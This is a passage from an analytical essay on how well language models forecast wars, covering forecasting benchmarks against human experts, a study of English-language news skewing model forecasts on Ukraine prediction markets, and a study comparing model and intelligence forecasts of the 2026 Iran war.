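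Researchers can avoid most leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but they might wait years to find out how long a war lasts. They can also use events that took place after a model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date rather than the stated training cutoff, because the training data may include events from months after that cutoff. A model that can search needs a frozen news archive, because search engines return articles that editors have since updated and rank pages partly by what happened later. Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues used such archives.

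February 2022 is still not a fair test for current models. Even without knowledge of the outcome, a model would have been trained on three or four years of text reassessing the Russian army. A model trained only on earlier text could be tested fairly, but it would be much weaker than the models officials use now.

### How models compare with people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about future events, so the answers can't be in the training data, as Epoch AI notes. Its questions come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms, and databases such as ACLED, which counts incidents of political violence.

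In the first rounds of ForecastBench, the median member of the public ranked just behind superforecasters and ahead of every model. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models had passed the public, but the best of them, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 to the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, when the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's had ranked above them on market questions.

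Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time and promised a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism of the old baseline is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) also supports its worry about copying, finding that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market price they were given.

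The newest comparison uses fresh human forecasts from a tournament that Metaculus runs between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how the team of the best bots scored against the professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
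| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of the ten individually beat every bot. On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are now about level with very good human forecasters, and papers that report a wide gap mostly tested older models. Like Tetlock's scores, these averages pool many subjects, so they don't measure judgements of resolve separately.

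### When a less accurate model still helps

An official who already has an analyst's estimate also needs to know whether a model would improve it. Suppose analysts give a weak country a 50% chance of holding out in a war where it does, and 10% in another where it doesn't. A model gives 90% and 60%. The analysts' average Brier score is 0.13, and the model's is worse, at 0.185. But averaging their forecasts gives 70% and 35%, which scores better than either, at 0.106. The model helps because its forecasts are too high overall, while the analysts' are too low. If it had learned the analysts' mistake from their articles, averaging would have helped little.

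Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four language models on 4,974 forecasting questions without giving them any news. The best model scored 25% worse than the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Combining the models with that forecast still improved its score by 3.4%. A later check on 1,173 questions found a similar gain but was too small to rule out chance.

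The models added most where few people had made forecasts. In the least active quarter of markets and crowds, the best combination gave the models a weight of about 20%, compared with 3% in the most active quarter. This suggests that models would add little to forecasts of a closely watched war and more to forecasts of an obscure one, although Llama's blanket yes answers came in the little-covered wars. Only 72 of the questions came from ACLED, and the gain on those was too uncertain to show whether the pattern holds for wars.

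The models added half as much when they were shown the outside forecast first. An official who wants a second opinion on an opponent's resolve should therefore ask the model before giving it the intelligence estimate. This is compatible with *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which found that in yes-or-no decisions, including geopolitical forecasts, a person and a machine do best together when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

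### Questions with an "if" in them

Governments usually ask about resolve in conditional questions, such as whether an opponent will stop if bombed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed such questions with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measure.

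A good conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose Washington bombs mainly when Hanoi is doing well. Hanoi would then be more likely to fight on in the months when bombs fall, even if the bombing made no difference. An official needs to know how Hanoi's decision would differ with and without the bombing, but only one of the two ever happens. The institute's researchers are therefore testing models on a strategy game, *Freeciv*, which they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

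## Ukraine prediction markets: what English-language war news does to a model's forecasts

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders who pay 8 cents are in effect giving the event an 8% chance. On Polymarket, people bet on whether Russia will capture a particular town by a particular date. In November 2025 the site had about 100 active bets on the war in Ukraine, worth almost $100 million, according to dev.ua's *The betting market for the war between Russia and Ukraine on Polymarket*. Each bet has a date and a price, so anyone can score the forecast afterward. That isn't possible for the officials who predicted Kyiv would fall within three days, because they gave no probability.

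Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, used prediction-market bets on the war in Ukraine to measure how far news coverage moves a language model's forecasts. They asked models the same question with different texts to read and compared the answers. This seems to be the closest published test of whether retrieved context can introduce errors into a model's forecasts.

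### Five levels of information

The team took 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five were territorial, about whether one side would control a town by a certain date. The other 46, which the team calls diplomatic, covered subjects such as negotiations, sanctions and whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. For each question the team picked about eight dates, typically 16 days apart. On each date the models made forecasts for seven points between six hours and seven days ahead, and the team compared each forecast with the market price at the point it was for.

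| Level | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Price only | A description of the market and its current price |
| Chart | The same, plus a chart of past prices |
| News | Price only, plus English-language news articles |
| Full English | Price only, plus the chart, the news, a war map and comments by Polymarket traders |
| Full English plus Ukrainian | All of that, plus Ukrainian-language military sources |

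The English news consisted of 16,457 articles from 2,217 websites. American outlets supplied 63% of them, Russian sources 2.8%, and Ukrainian outlets that publish in English 2.1%. The Ukrainian sources were 16 channels on the messaging service Telegram, several of them run by serving or reserve officers, along with a defence news site and the General Staff's daily casualty figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made forecasts without access to the outcomes. The researchers added Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as a control because its training data ran past the dates on which the questions resolved. Such leakage normally spoils a forecasting test. Here, if a model trained on the outcomes still made wrong forecasts when given the news, lack of that information could not be the reason. The four models made about 93,000 predictions in total.

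### From the market price to the full file

Traders overrated Russia's chances. Prices on the 65 territorial questions averaged 3.5 percentage points above the outcomes. Only 3 of the questions (4.6%) resolved yes, so the average price was about 8 cents if each question counts equally.

The models' week-ahead forecasts were also too high compared with the price a week later. The table gives the average excess in percentage points.

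| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | +1.8 | +1.0 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Full English | +2.3 | +3.4 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| Full English plus Ukrainian | +2.0 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +3.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages show how its forecast for a typical town would change as it is given more material, though Khandoga and colleagues don't track any single town this way. Suppose a market asks whether Russia will take a town by the end of next month, and the price a week from now will be 8 cents. Pro would forecast 9% if shown only today's price, 11.4% with the full English material, and 11.3% with the Ukrainian sources added.

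Reading more also made the forecasts less accurate. The researchers compared each model's average error with that of a forecaster who just repeats the current price. In the next table, a positive number means the model did worse than that forecaster.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
| Chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
| News | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
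| Full English | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| Full English plus Ukrainian | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

All three models forecast better with only the market price and a chart than with all the English material. On the diplomatic questions, the English material didn't worsen their forecasts, and it slightly improved Flash's.

Khandoga and colleagues then looked at the cases in which English material had raised a model's forecast of capture. These increases were wrong 64% of the time for Pro, 71% for GPT-5-mini, and 72% for both Flash and the control model. But when given only the market price, the control model made forecasts with almost no bias, and its average error was 10.4% smaller than the error from repeating that price. They conclude that the distortion lies mainly in the sources and will appear in any system that reads them.

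The paper describes only one question in detail, a Polymarket question on whether Zelensky would wear a suit before June 2025. The late Pope's funeral fell within that period, and the three models put the chance at 91 to 95%, reasoning that heads of state dress formally for funerals. The control model gave 33%. Zelensky had not worn a suit since the day of the invasion, as a deliberate wartime statement. The models' reasoning was sensible, but they lacked, or didn't use, a fact that most Ukrainians know. The specialists of early 2022 were similarly fluent about a country whose army they had hardly studied. Because the error came from a missing or unused fact, it is little evidence of whether war reporting tilts forecasts towards Russia.

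### Two different yardsticks

The market's bias of 3.5 points is the gap between its prices and what happened. The models' bias, 2.0 points before they were given the English material and 3.4 after, is the gap between their forecasts and a later market price. The figures therefore aren't directly comparable, though Khandoga and colleagues conclude from them that the models started out less biased than the market and that the English material brought them nearly up to its level. For example, if 5% of towns fall, traders estimate 8.5% and a model forecasts 10.5%, the model is 2 points above the traders and 5.5 points above the actual rate.

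So the models were probably more biased than the traders before they read any news. The researchers come close to saying this when they write that the true distortion "is likely larger" than their estimates. In an earlier abstract, in the *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference* (2026), they called prices a "ground truth proxy" and promised to measure how far beliefs "fall from reality". In the later text they refer to deviation from an external reference, which is more accurate.

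The price-only forecasts also don't isolate what the models learned in training, because the prompt included the current price. Forecasts for six hours and one day ahead were slightly below the later price, and the excess appeared only at longer intervals. Falling prices may explain some of that excess. Traders started too high and every price has to finish at 0 or 100, so prices must have fallen on average before the questions closed. A model that always repeated the current price would therefore look biased towards Russia, and its average excess would show how much of the 2.0 points comes from falling prices.

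The comparison between levels holds despite these objections, because forecasts with and without the English material are measured against the same later price. The material raised the average forecast by 1.4 points. The increase is too large to attribute to chance for Pro and GPT-5-mini, but Flash's increase of half a point could be chance.

An extra 1.4 points on a forecast of 8 or 9% would not change many decisions. Bias made up only 2 to 9% of the models' squared error, and the rest was scatter in both directions. If a bias of 3.4 points accounts for 5% of a model's squared error, the model typically misses by about 15 points. Bias matters more when somebody adds forecasts together, because the scatter cancels out. On the averages above, traders' prices implied about five captures across the 65 questions and the models' full-English forecasts about seven, while three happened.

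### Why raising a forecast was usually a mistake

The experiment's strongest-sounding finding is that pushes towards capture were wrong 64 to 72% of the time. The researchers tested this against 50%, as though a price were equally likely to rise or fall, but the price of an unlikely event usually falls. Suppose 100 towns each have a true 10% chance of capture and a price of 10 cents, and ten are captured. A model that raises every forecast from 10% to 11% has moved the wrong way for the other 90, though each forecast is only one point above the true chance.

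The imbalance is smaller over one week than over a market's whole life, but a bet on an unlikely capture still tends to lose value in a week when nothing happens. Because 62 of 65 questions resolved no, even random increases would probably have been wrong more than half the time. The control model faced the same falling prices, which could also explain why it did no better than the others.

The right benchmark is how often prices fell in the weeks when the models raised their forecasts. If prices fell 70% of the time regardless, the increases carried no information, but if they fell only half the time, the English material misled the models. To test whether the wording was responsible, Khandoga and colleagues reran the forecasts with the question reversed, asking whether Russia would fail to capture the town. That doesn't help here, because the same towns held under either wording.

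The paper's proposed trading rule has the same problem. The rule ignores every forecast that the price will rise, and with it all three models went from doing worse than repeating the market price to doing better. But ignoring those forecasts will look good in any year when almost no bets on a capture pay off.

### Which text did the damage

The abstract attributes the loss of accuracy to English news, but the full English level also contains a chart, a map and comments from people betting on the question. Going from the price alone to the full English material lowered accuracy by 6.3 points for Flash, 6.5 for GPT-5-mini and 12 for Pro. By a rough estimate, the news by itself accounts for about 60% of the loss for Flash and GPT-5-mini, but only 2.4 of Pro's 12 points. Most of Pro's loss came when it had to combine all the material, even though the chart alone had improved its accuracy.

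Flash and Pro share their training data but differ in how long they reason. The full English material moved Pro's forecasts about five times as far as Flash's. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning amplifies the slant in the text, and that choosing a more cautious model can matter more than improving its sources. That would be useful to buyers of such systems, but the researchers acknowledge that it rests on one pair of models from 2025.

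The researchers also searched 444 of the models' written explanations for signs of slant. "Advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The models wrote 60 times about what would follow if Russia succeeded, and never about what would follow if Ukraine did. But Russia was attacking, so questions about whether it would take a town would naturally lead to sentences about Russia advancing. All the explanations came from the full English level, so to show that the articles supplied the wording, the researchers would have to compare these explanations with ones written without the articles.

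About half of the models' explanations for their forecasts mentioned the Institute for the Study of War, which publishes daily assessments and maps of the front. Forecasts that cited it got the direction of the price change right 50.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those that didn't. Forecasts that cited Russian officials were right 61.9% of the time, against 51.9% for those that didn't. The researchers suggest that models give less weight to sentences beginning "Russia claims" but treat the institute's detailed accounts of offensives as evidence that towns will fall. They warn that the difference may arise only because the institute writes more about hard cases.

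If they are right, a false claim does more harm once a trusted outlet has repeated it. False claims are also getting easier to make. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian sources use AI-generated videos to claim control of ground that Russian troops have not taken.

### Where the traders' 3.5 points came from

Khandoga and colleagues suspect that the traders share the slant of English coverage. Other researchers have found that traders overprice unlikely events on other subjects too. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. People who bought contracts below 10 cents lost 6.3% of their money when each market counted equally, and 19.3% when each dollar did. But buyers gained 4.1% when the researchers combined related markets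 and counted each group once. In politics, the losses appeared under both main calculations.

Similarly, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets sit too close to 50%, both on Polymarket and on its American rival Kalshi, which makes unlikely events too expensive. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Markets on whether a town will fall by a deadline are of this kind.

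The general taste for long shots may not explain the full 3.5 cents. On a contract costing 8 cents, losses of 6.3 to 19.3% come to about 0.5 to 1.5 cents. But the loss in the war markets alone could be larger than the average for the whole site.

Bets on whether Ukraine would retake a town would distinguish between the two explanations. Traders should underprice a Ukrainian advance if coverage makes them expect Russian success, but overprice both sides' advances if they just like long shots. The published results don't include this comparison.

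The 3.5-point gap is also less certain than the researchers' test implies. If each question counts equally, one capture shifts the average by 1.5 points, so two more captures at the same prices would have cut the gap to about 0.4. The test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in ten million, but it treated 382 forecast dates as separate evidence, even though all the dates for one question share the same outcome. By a rough calculation, counting each question once raises the probability to about one in fifty. The traders' prices were probably too high, but the exact figure is unreliable.

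Even the outcomes are open to question, because Polymarket settles these bets using maps by the Institute for the Study of War and the Ukrainian project DeepState. On 15 November 2025, as a bet on the town of Myrnohrad was about to resolve, somebody altered the institute's map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute disavowed the edit and removed the employee, and that some gamblers stood to make returns of up to 33,000%. If that bet is among the 65 and counts as a yes, only two of the captures were real, and the traders' error was closer to 5 points.

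Traders may have been misinformed by sources other than newspapers. Polymarket publishes AI-written news timelines beside its bets, and CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found invented stories in them.

### What the Ukrainian sources changed

Adding Ukrainian sources lowered bias by 0.3 points each for Flash and GPT-5-mini and by 0.1 for Pro. This cancelled 57% of the bias that the English material had added to Flash's forecasts, 18% for GPT-5-mini and 4% for Pro.

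Average errors also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Flash did better with the Ukrainian sources on 37 of the 65 questions, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in six. The researchers say that Pro did better on a majority of questions, but they report 32 of 65, which is just under half. On the diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian sources raised the errors of both Gemini models by about 6%, presumably because military bloggers write little about sanctions.

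Every Ukrainian channel took Ukraine's side, as the researchers intended. Nearly all the towns in the sample held, so any source that made a model doubt Russian success would have appeared to correct its forecasts. In a year when many towns fell, the same channels might have made the forecasts worse, much as reports from Afghan commanders would have in July 2021. Repeating the test with posts from Russian military bloggers, or with the same amount of unrelated Ukrainian text, would help show whether the models had learned something about the front or just absorbed another slant.

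The language changed along with the viewpoint, and may have an effect of its own. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six leading models seven factual questions about the war, all linked to Russian propaganda, and found that their answers varied with the language of the question. The study did not test forecasts.

Khandoga and colleagues openly argue that English coverage encourages a "low-agency, offense-dominant view of Ukraine" that resembles later political arguments for concessions. Several of them are members of OpenBabylon, a company that customises language models for underrepresented languages and would benefit if customers distrusted English sources. None of this alters the figures, and they report the weak results along with the strong ones. But it probably influenced the question they asked, since they tested whether English text overstates Russian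 success and never ran the equivalent test on Ukrainian text.

### Towns and governments

All the evidence of bias comes from forecasts about territory. Whether Russia takes a town by March depends mostly on capability, such as the number of troops nearby, the state of the defences and the time left. The front-line units' will to fight matters too, but the government's resolve has little effect. Ukraine could fight on or accept a settlement regardless of how many of the 65 places it held.

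The diplomatic questions come closer to measuring resolve, because agreeing to a ceasefire means deciding to stop fighting. On these questions, the English material didn't make forecasts worse, but the Ukrainian military sources did. If anything, this gives officials more reason to distrust those sources than English reporting when judging whether Kyiv or Moscow will give up. But the diplomatic set mixes questions about talks with questions about sanctions and clothing, so it isn't a test of resolve either.

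Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on another war. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) covers the war between Israel and Hamas as well as Ukraine, but it used models to label BBC and Guardian articles as left, centre or right, which reveals little about whether readers will overrate an army. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, labelled 22.2% of the BBC's coverage as left-leaning before the war in Ukraine began and 33.0% afterwards.

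*LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave 21 models pretend portfolios and live news, and tracked their bets on whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025. On 13 October most of the models switched from no to yes after Zelensky said the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine and reports appeared that President Trump was sharing intelligence to help Kyiv strike Russian energy sites. The second report gives little reason to expect peace. The price hardly moved that day, so the switch earned nothing at first, but a rise on 17 and 18 October brought the models a profit. Here the news made the models too quick to expect that a government would stop fighting, which is closer to the mistake American officials made about Hanoi than anything in the 65 questions about towns.

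## Iran, 2026: officials and language models forecast the same war

The Polymarket bets on Ukraine revealed little about any government's resolve. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the main uncertainty was whether Iran's government would give in under heavy bombing. Intelligence analysts forecast this using secret reports, while five language models used the daily news.

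### From the first strikes to December

American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and some 40 senior figures, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within ten days.

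The two sides reached a ceasefire on 7 April, but peace talks in Pakistan then collapsed and President Trump blockaded Iran's ports. According to Ynet's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, a second agreement on 17 June was meant to reopen the strait and start 60 days of nuclear talks. Turse (2026) pointed out in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that this amounted to the prewar position of an open strait and no nuclear deal.

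Iran soon resumed attacks on ships, and by 8 July Turse reported that the truce had crumbled. American aircraft bombed Iran for ten nights in a row that month. Trump ordered a much larger assault in late July but called it off after regional leaders objected. On 27 July ABC7's *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) noted that neither side had reported an attack for three days. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a nuclear deal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an economic campaign to "collapse the regime".

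In early November, Iranian talks with Qatari mediators ended with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The blockade remained in force, Iran still claimed control of the strait, and the two sides continued to exchange strikes, though less intensely than in March.

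The war was then 282 days old. In mid-May, when it was 74 days old, past wars between states implied an even chance that it would end by day 261. It passed day 261 on 16 November.

By late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. Iran has roughly 90 million people, so about one in 30,000 had died, compared with at least one in 40 among the Vietnamese Communists. The bombing mainly hit leaders, weapons and trade, so a breaking point measured in deaths would not have helped a forecaster predict this war.

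### What Netanyahu promised and Trump assumed

On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the case for war to Trump in the White House Situation Room. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) carries the New York Times account of the meeting. Netanyahu's team said that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks, and that the government would be too weak to close the strait and unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. They also said that Israel's intelligence service could help start an uprising during the bombing. These predictions have largely not come true, as The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM’s prewar regime change forecast was ‘farcical’* pointed out.

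When General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Trump that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, Trump assumed that the Iranian government would capitulate first. He said the war would be over within six weeks. Iran's weak response to the bombing of June 2025 had strengthened his expectation of a quick war. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* also cites the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

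Neither case was a good guide. In February 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader and called on Iranians to overthrow the government, which gave it more reason to keep fighting than it had in June 2025, when it was not fighting for its existence.

In mid-March Trump said of Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked." He privately asked aides why Iran had not surrendered. In June the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that he may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could close the strait. A White House spokesperson replied that the whole administration had been prepared for anything Iran might do.

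### What the agencies had told him

American analysts assessed Netanyahu's presentation overnight and reported on 12 February. They divided it into four aims and judged two achievable: killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They thought the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular government, were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical", though he added that war is unpredictable and the government might fall. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem" and his decision would not depend on it.

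About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council completed a classified report on what would follow an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that the council considered a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broad one against its institutions. In both cases, it expected the clergy and the military to follow their procedures for replacing Khamenei and stay in power.

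Days before the attack, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also warned Trump that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons. She said Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike American allies.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Position on 7 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Netanyahu | Iran too weak to close the strait; an uprising could topple the government | Iran had closed the strait; government in power |
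| 12 February | US intelligence | Killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military reach achievable; regime change not | Khamenei dead; Iran still claiming attacks on ships; government in power |
| About 21 February | National Intelligence Council | Even a large assault unlikely to oust the government | Government in power |
| Late February | Gabbard | Harder-line successor possible; Iran likely to try to close the strait and strike allies | Hard-line successor; Iran had done both |
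| Early May | CIA | Iran could endure the blockade for 90 to 120 days, perhaps longer, before severe hardship | No nuclear deal after seven months |
| July | US intelligence | More strikes unlikely to soften Iran's position | No nuclear deal |

Much of this record comes from unnamed officials, who have good reason to leak warnings that proved right but not those that proved wrong. The dates of the reports make this less of a concern. The Washington Post described the council's report on 7 March, when the war was a week old and nobody knew whether the government would last. In mid-March, Nakashima, Strobel and George's *US intelligence says Iran’s regime is consolidating power* quoted a person familiar with the assessments who said of Trump, "He was told in advance." Some evidence is also on the record, as ABC News reported that Ratcliffe told members of Congress that the agencies had briefed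 the president on what would happen if Khamenei died.

The agencies did worse on capability. Analysts had called crippling Iran's military reach achievable, but in early May the CIA estimated that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. That week Trump put the remaining missiles at 18 or 19%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that Iran could use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. A reader in February would have taken "achievable" as encouragement, but Caine's warning about the strait was the better guide.

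### The July forecast about bombing

In July, while American aircraft were bombing Iran every night, US intelligence agencies finished another assessment, written mainly by the CIA according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN HOLDS FIRM* (2026). They concluded that such strikes were unlikely to have much effect on Iran's government or soften its negotiating position. They saw the two countries as stuck in what the Washington Post called "an indefinite limbo between peace and war" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026). The next day Trump said that Iran "desperately" wanted talks (DeCamp, *US Intelligence Assessment Says the US Cannot Bomb Iran Into Capitulation*, 2026).

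Robert Johnson's group had said much the same about Hanoi in 1964, and so far the forecast about Tehran has also held. The nuclear talks expired in August without a deal, and there was still none four months later. But the analysts were judging strikes like those already under way. Trump called off the larger assault, so nobody knows whether heavier bombing would have worked better. The United States was also bombing in response to attacks on ships, so Iran was already defiant when the strikes came, and its defiance that month is weak evidence of their effect.

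### Whether Iran was close to breaking

Some American officials thought the war had brought Iran close to collapse. In May a senior intelligence official described the blockade as "accelerating systemic economic collapse" and said that Iran's leaders were in hiding. The White House put Iran's losses at $500 million a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) contrasts these statements with a CIA estimate, which the White House received the same week, that Iran could hold out for months. Iran was storing oil on idle tankers and slowing its wells to keep them usable, which gave it more time. Another official thought even the CIA had underestimated how much hardship Iran could bear.

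Some evidence pointed to weakness in the Iranian government. Gabbard told senators in March that it was degraded but intact (*Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A Western security source told Nakashima and colleagues that the surviving leaders were confused, paranoid and struggling to communicate, but the same reporters found no overt signs of defections.

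In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, describes two explanations for Iran's refusal to settle. Some Western observers think that nobody in Tehran has the authority to make peace. Bucy thinks that the strikes moved power to military hardliners, who expect their enemies to kill them anyway and believe that harming those enemies is safer than being cautious. The breakdown of the June agreement fits both explanations, since Iran's negotiators may have been unable to control its forces, or the renewed attacks may have been deliberate. Bucy concedes that the government's factions could split if it survives for a few more years.

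Nine months of survival counts heavily against the boldest forecasts of collapse. A government with a 50% chance of falling each month would last nine months about one time in 500. But one with a 5% chance each month would last that long 63% of the time, so Iran's government could still be fragile, as Bessent's campaign in August assumed.

Iran's leaders were also forecasting American resolve. In May, an American official said they were increasingly confident that they could outlast Washington's political will, and they had some reason to be. Trump explained the June agreement to confidants by citing a poll in which nearly 80% of Americans wanted a deal whatever its terms. After his party's heavy losses in the November midterms, he told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But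 he kept the blockade and did not drop his demands on Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran had not outlasted him.

### Five models and eleven dates

While the first week of the war was still recent, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked language models to forecast it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The developers had finished training all five before the war, which should have prevented outcome leakage. The researchers worked as follows:

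1. They chose 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, from the news and from interviews with five people in the Middle East.
2. For each one, they collected articles that 12 news outlets had published since 1 February and before the event. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. They put the newest first and cut the text off at 480,000 characters.
3. They wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, three to five for each point, such as whether Iran would retaliate. They also asked five open questions at every point, including how and when the war would end.
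4. They put each question to each model once, on its own, and asked for an analysis and a probability.
5. Two of them read every answer to the checkable questions, agreed on the probability it gave, and compared it with what had happened at least a week later.

On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models gave American strikes a 75 to 90% chance. Yet when asked how the conflict would end, all five described a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. GPT-5.4 expected a narrow nuclear deal through Omani mediators. Because the questions were separate, a model could give forecasts that were hard to reconcile. Judging by its scores, GPT-5.4 gave strikes a 75% chance and also gave a 60% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force.

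Once the bombing started, the models predicted that it would push Iran to negotiate under duress. Trump made a similar mistake, though he expected Iran to capitulate rather than bargain.

The models did better on the consequences of Khamenei's killing. Most wrote that a new leader would have to look strong and would be more likely to escalate than negotiate. But they did not entirely dismiss the possibility of collapse. On 6 March, Kimi was still writing about a possible civil war. When the researchers asked on 28 February whether a rebel army could emerge inside Iran, the five models' average score was 0.51, about what a forecaster gets by answering 50%.

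Li and colleagues credit the models with seeing past the example of June 2025. Claude, for instance, wrote that the earlier war had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of total war. In its full answer, Claude attributed that idea to an article from the magazine Responsible Statecraft. Choosing the right article from hundreds is a useful skill, but the sound analysis was already in the prompt. The Iran study therefore can't show whether a model would resist a mistaken consensus like the one about Kyiv.

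### The archived timelines against the calendar

Li and colleagues summarised when each model expected the fighting to ease, combining the two Chinese models. The last column compares the answers of 6 March with what has happened since.

| Model | Answers of 27–28 February | Answers of 6 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Easing in 1–4 weeks, interim framework in 1–3 months | First real easing in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict | Ceasefire came four days after the window closed; no settlement |
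| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks | June agreement came 19 days late and broke down |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | Heavy fighting for 4–8 weeks, hostilities over in 3–6 months | Heavy fighting stopped after about 4½ weeks; strikes continued in December |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Easing and political transition in 2–6 weeks | Easing in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict | Ceasefire came within the window; no settlement |

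The forecasts of a pause were good, but those of a lasting end to the fighting were too hopeful. The exceptions were the three models that expected a frozen conflict, much like the indefinite limbo that the July assessment described four months later.

Trump forecast the length of the heavy fighting about as well as the models did. His six-week timetable ran to 11 April, and the ceasefire came on 7 April. The clearer difference is that he wrongly expected the ceasefire to end the conflict, while by 6 March the models' forecasts described a truce that would leave the quarrel unsettled.

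Li and colleagues say that the models moved from expecting quick containment to expecting a long, exhausting conflict. The predicted windows for a first pause moved less than this suggests. GPT-5.4's window went from 1–4 weeks to 2–4 weeks, and the models mostly changed what they expected to happen after the pause. The researchers also wrote the summaries themselves. The windows have no probabilities attached, and a window several weeks wide is more likely to be right than a single date.

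### What an average score of 0.72 means

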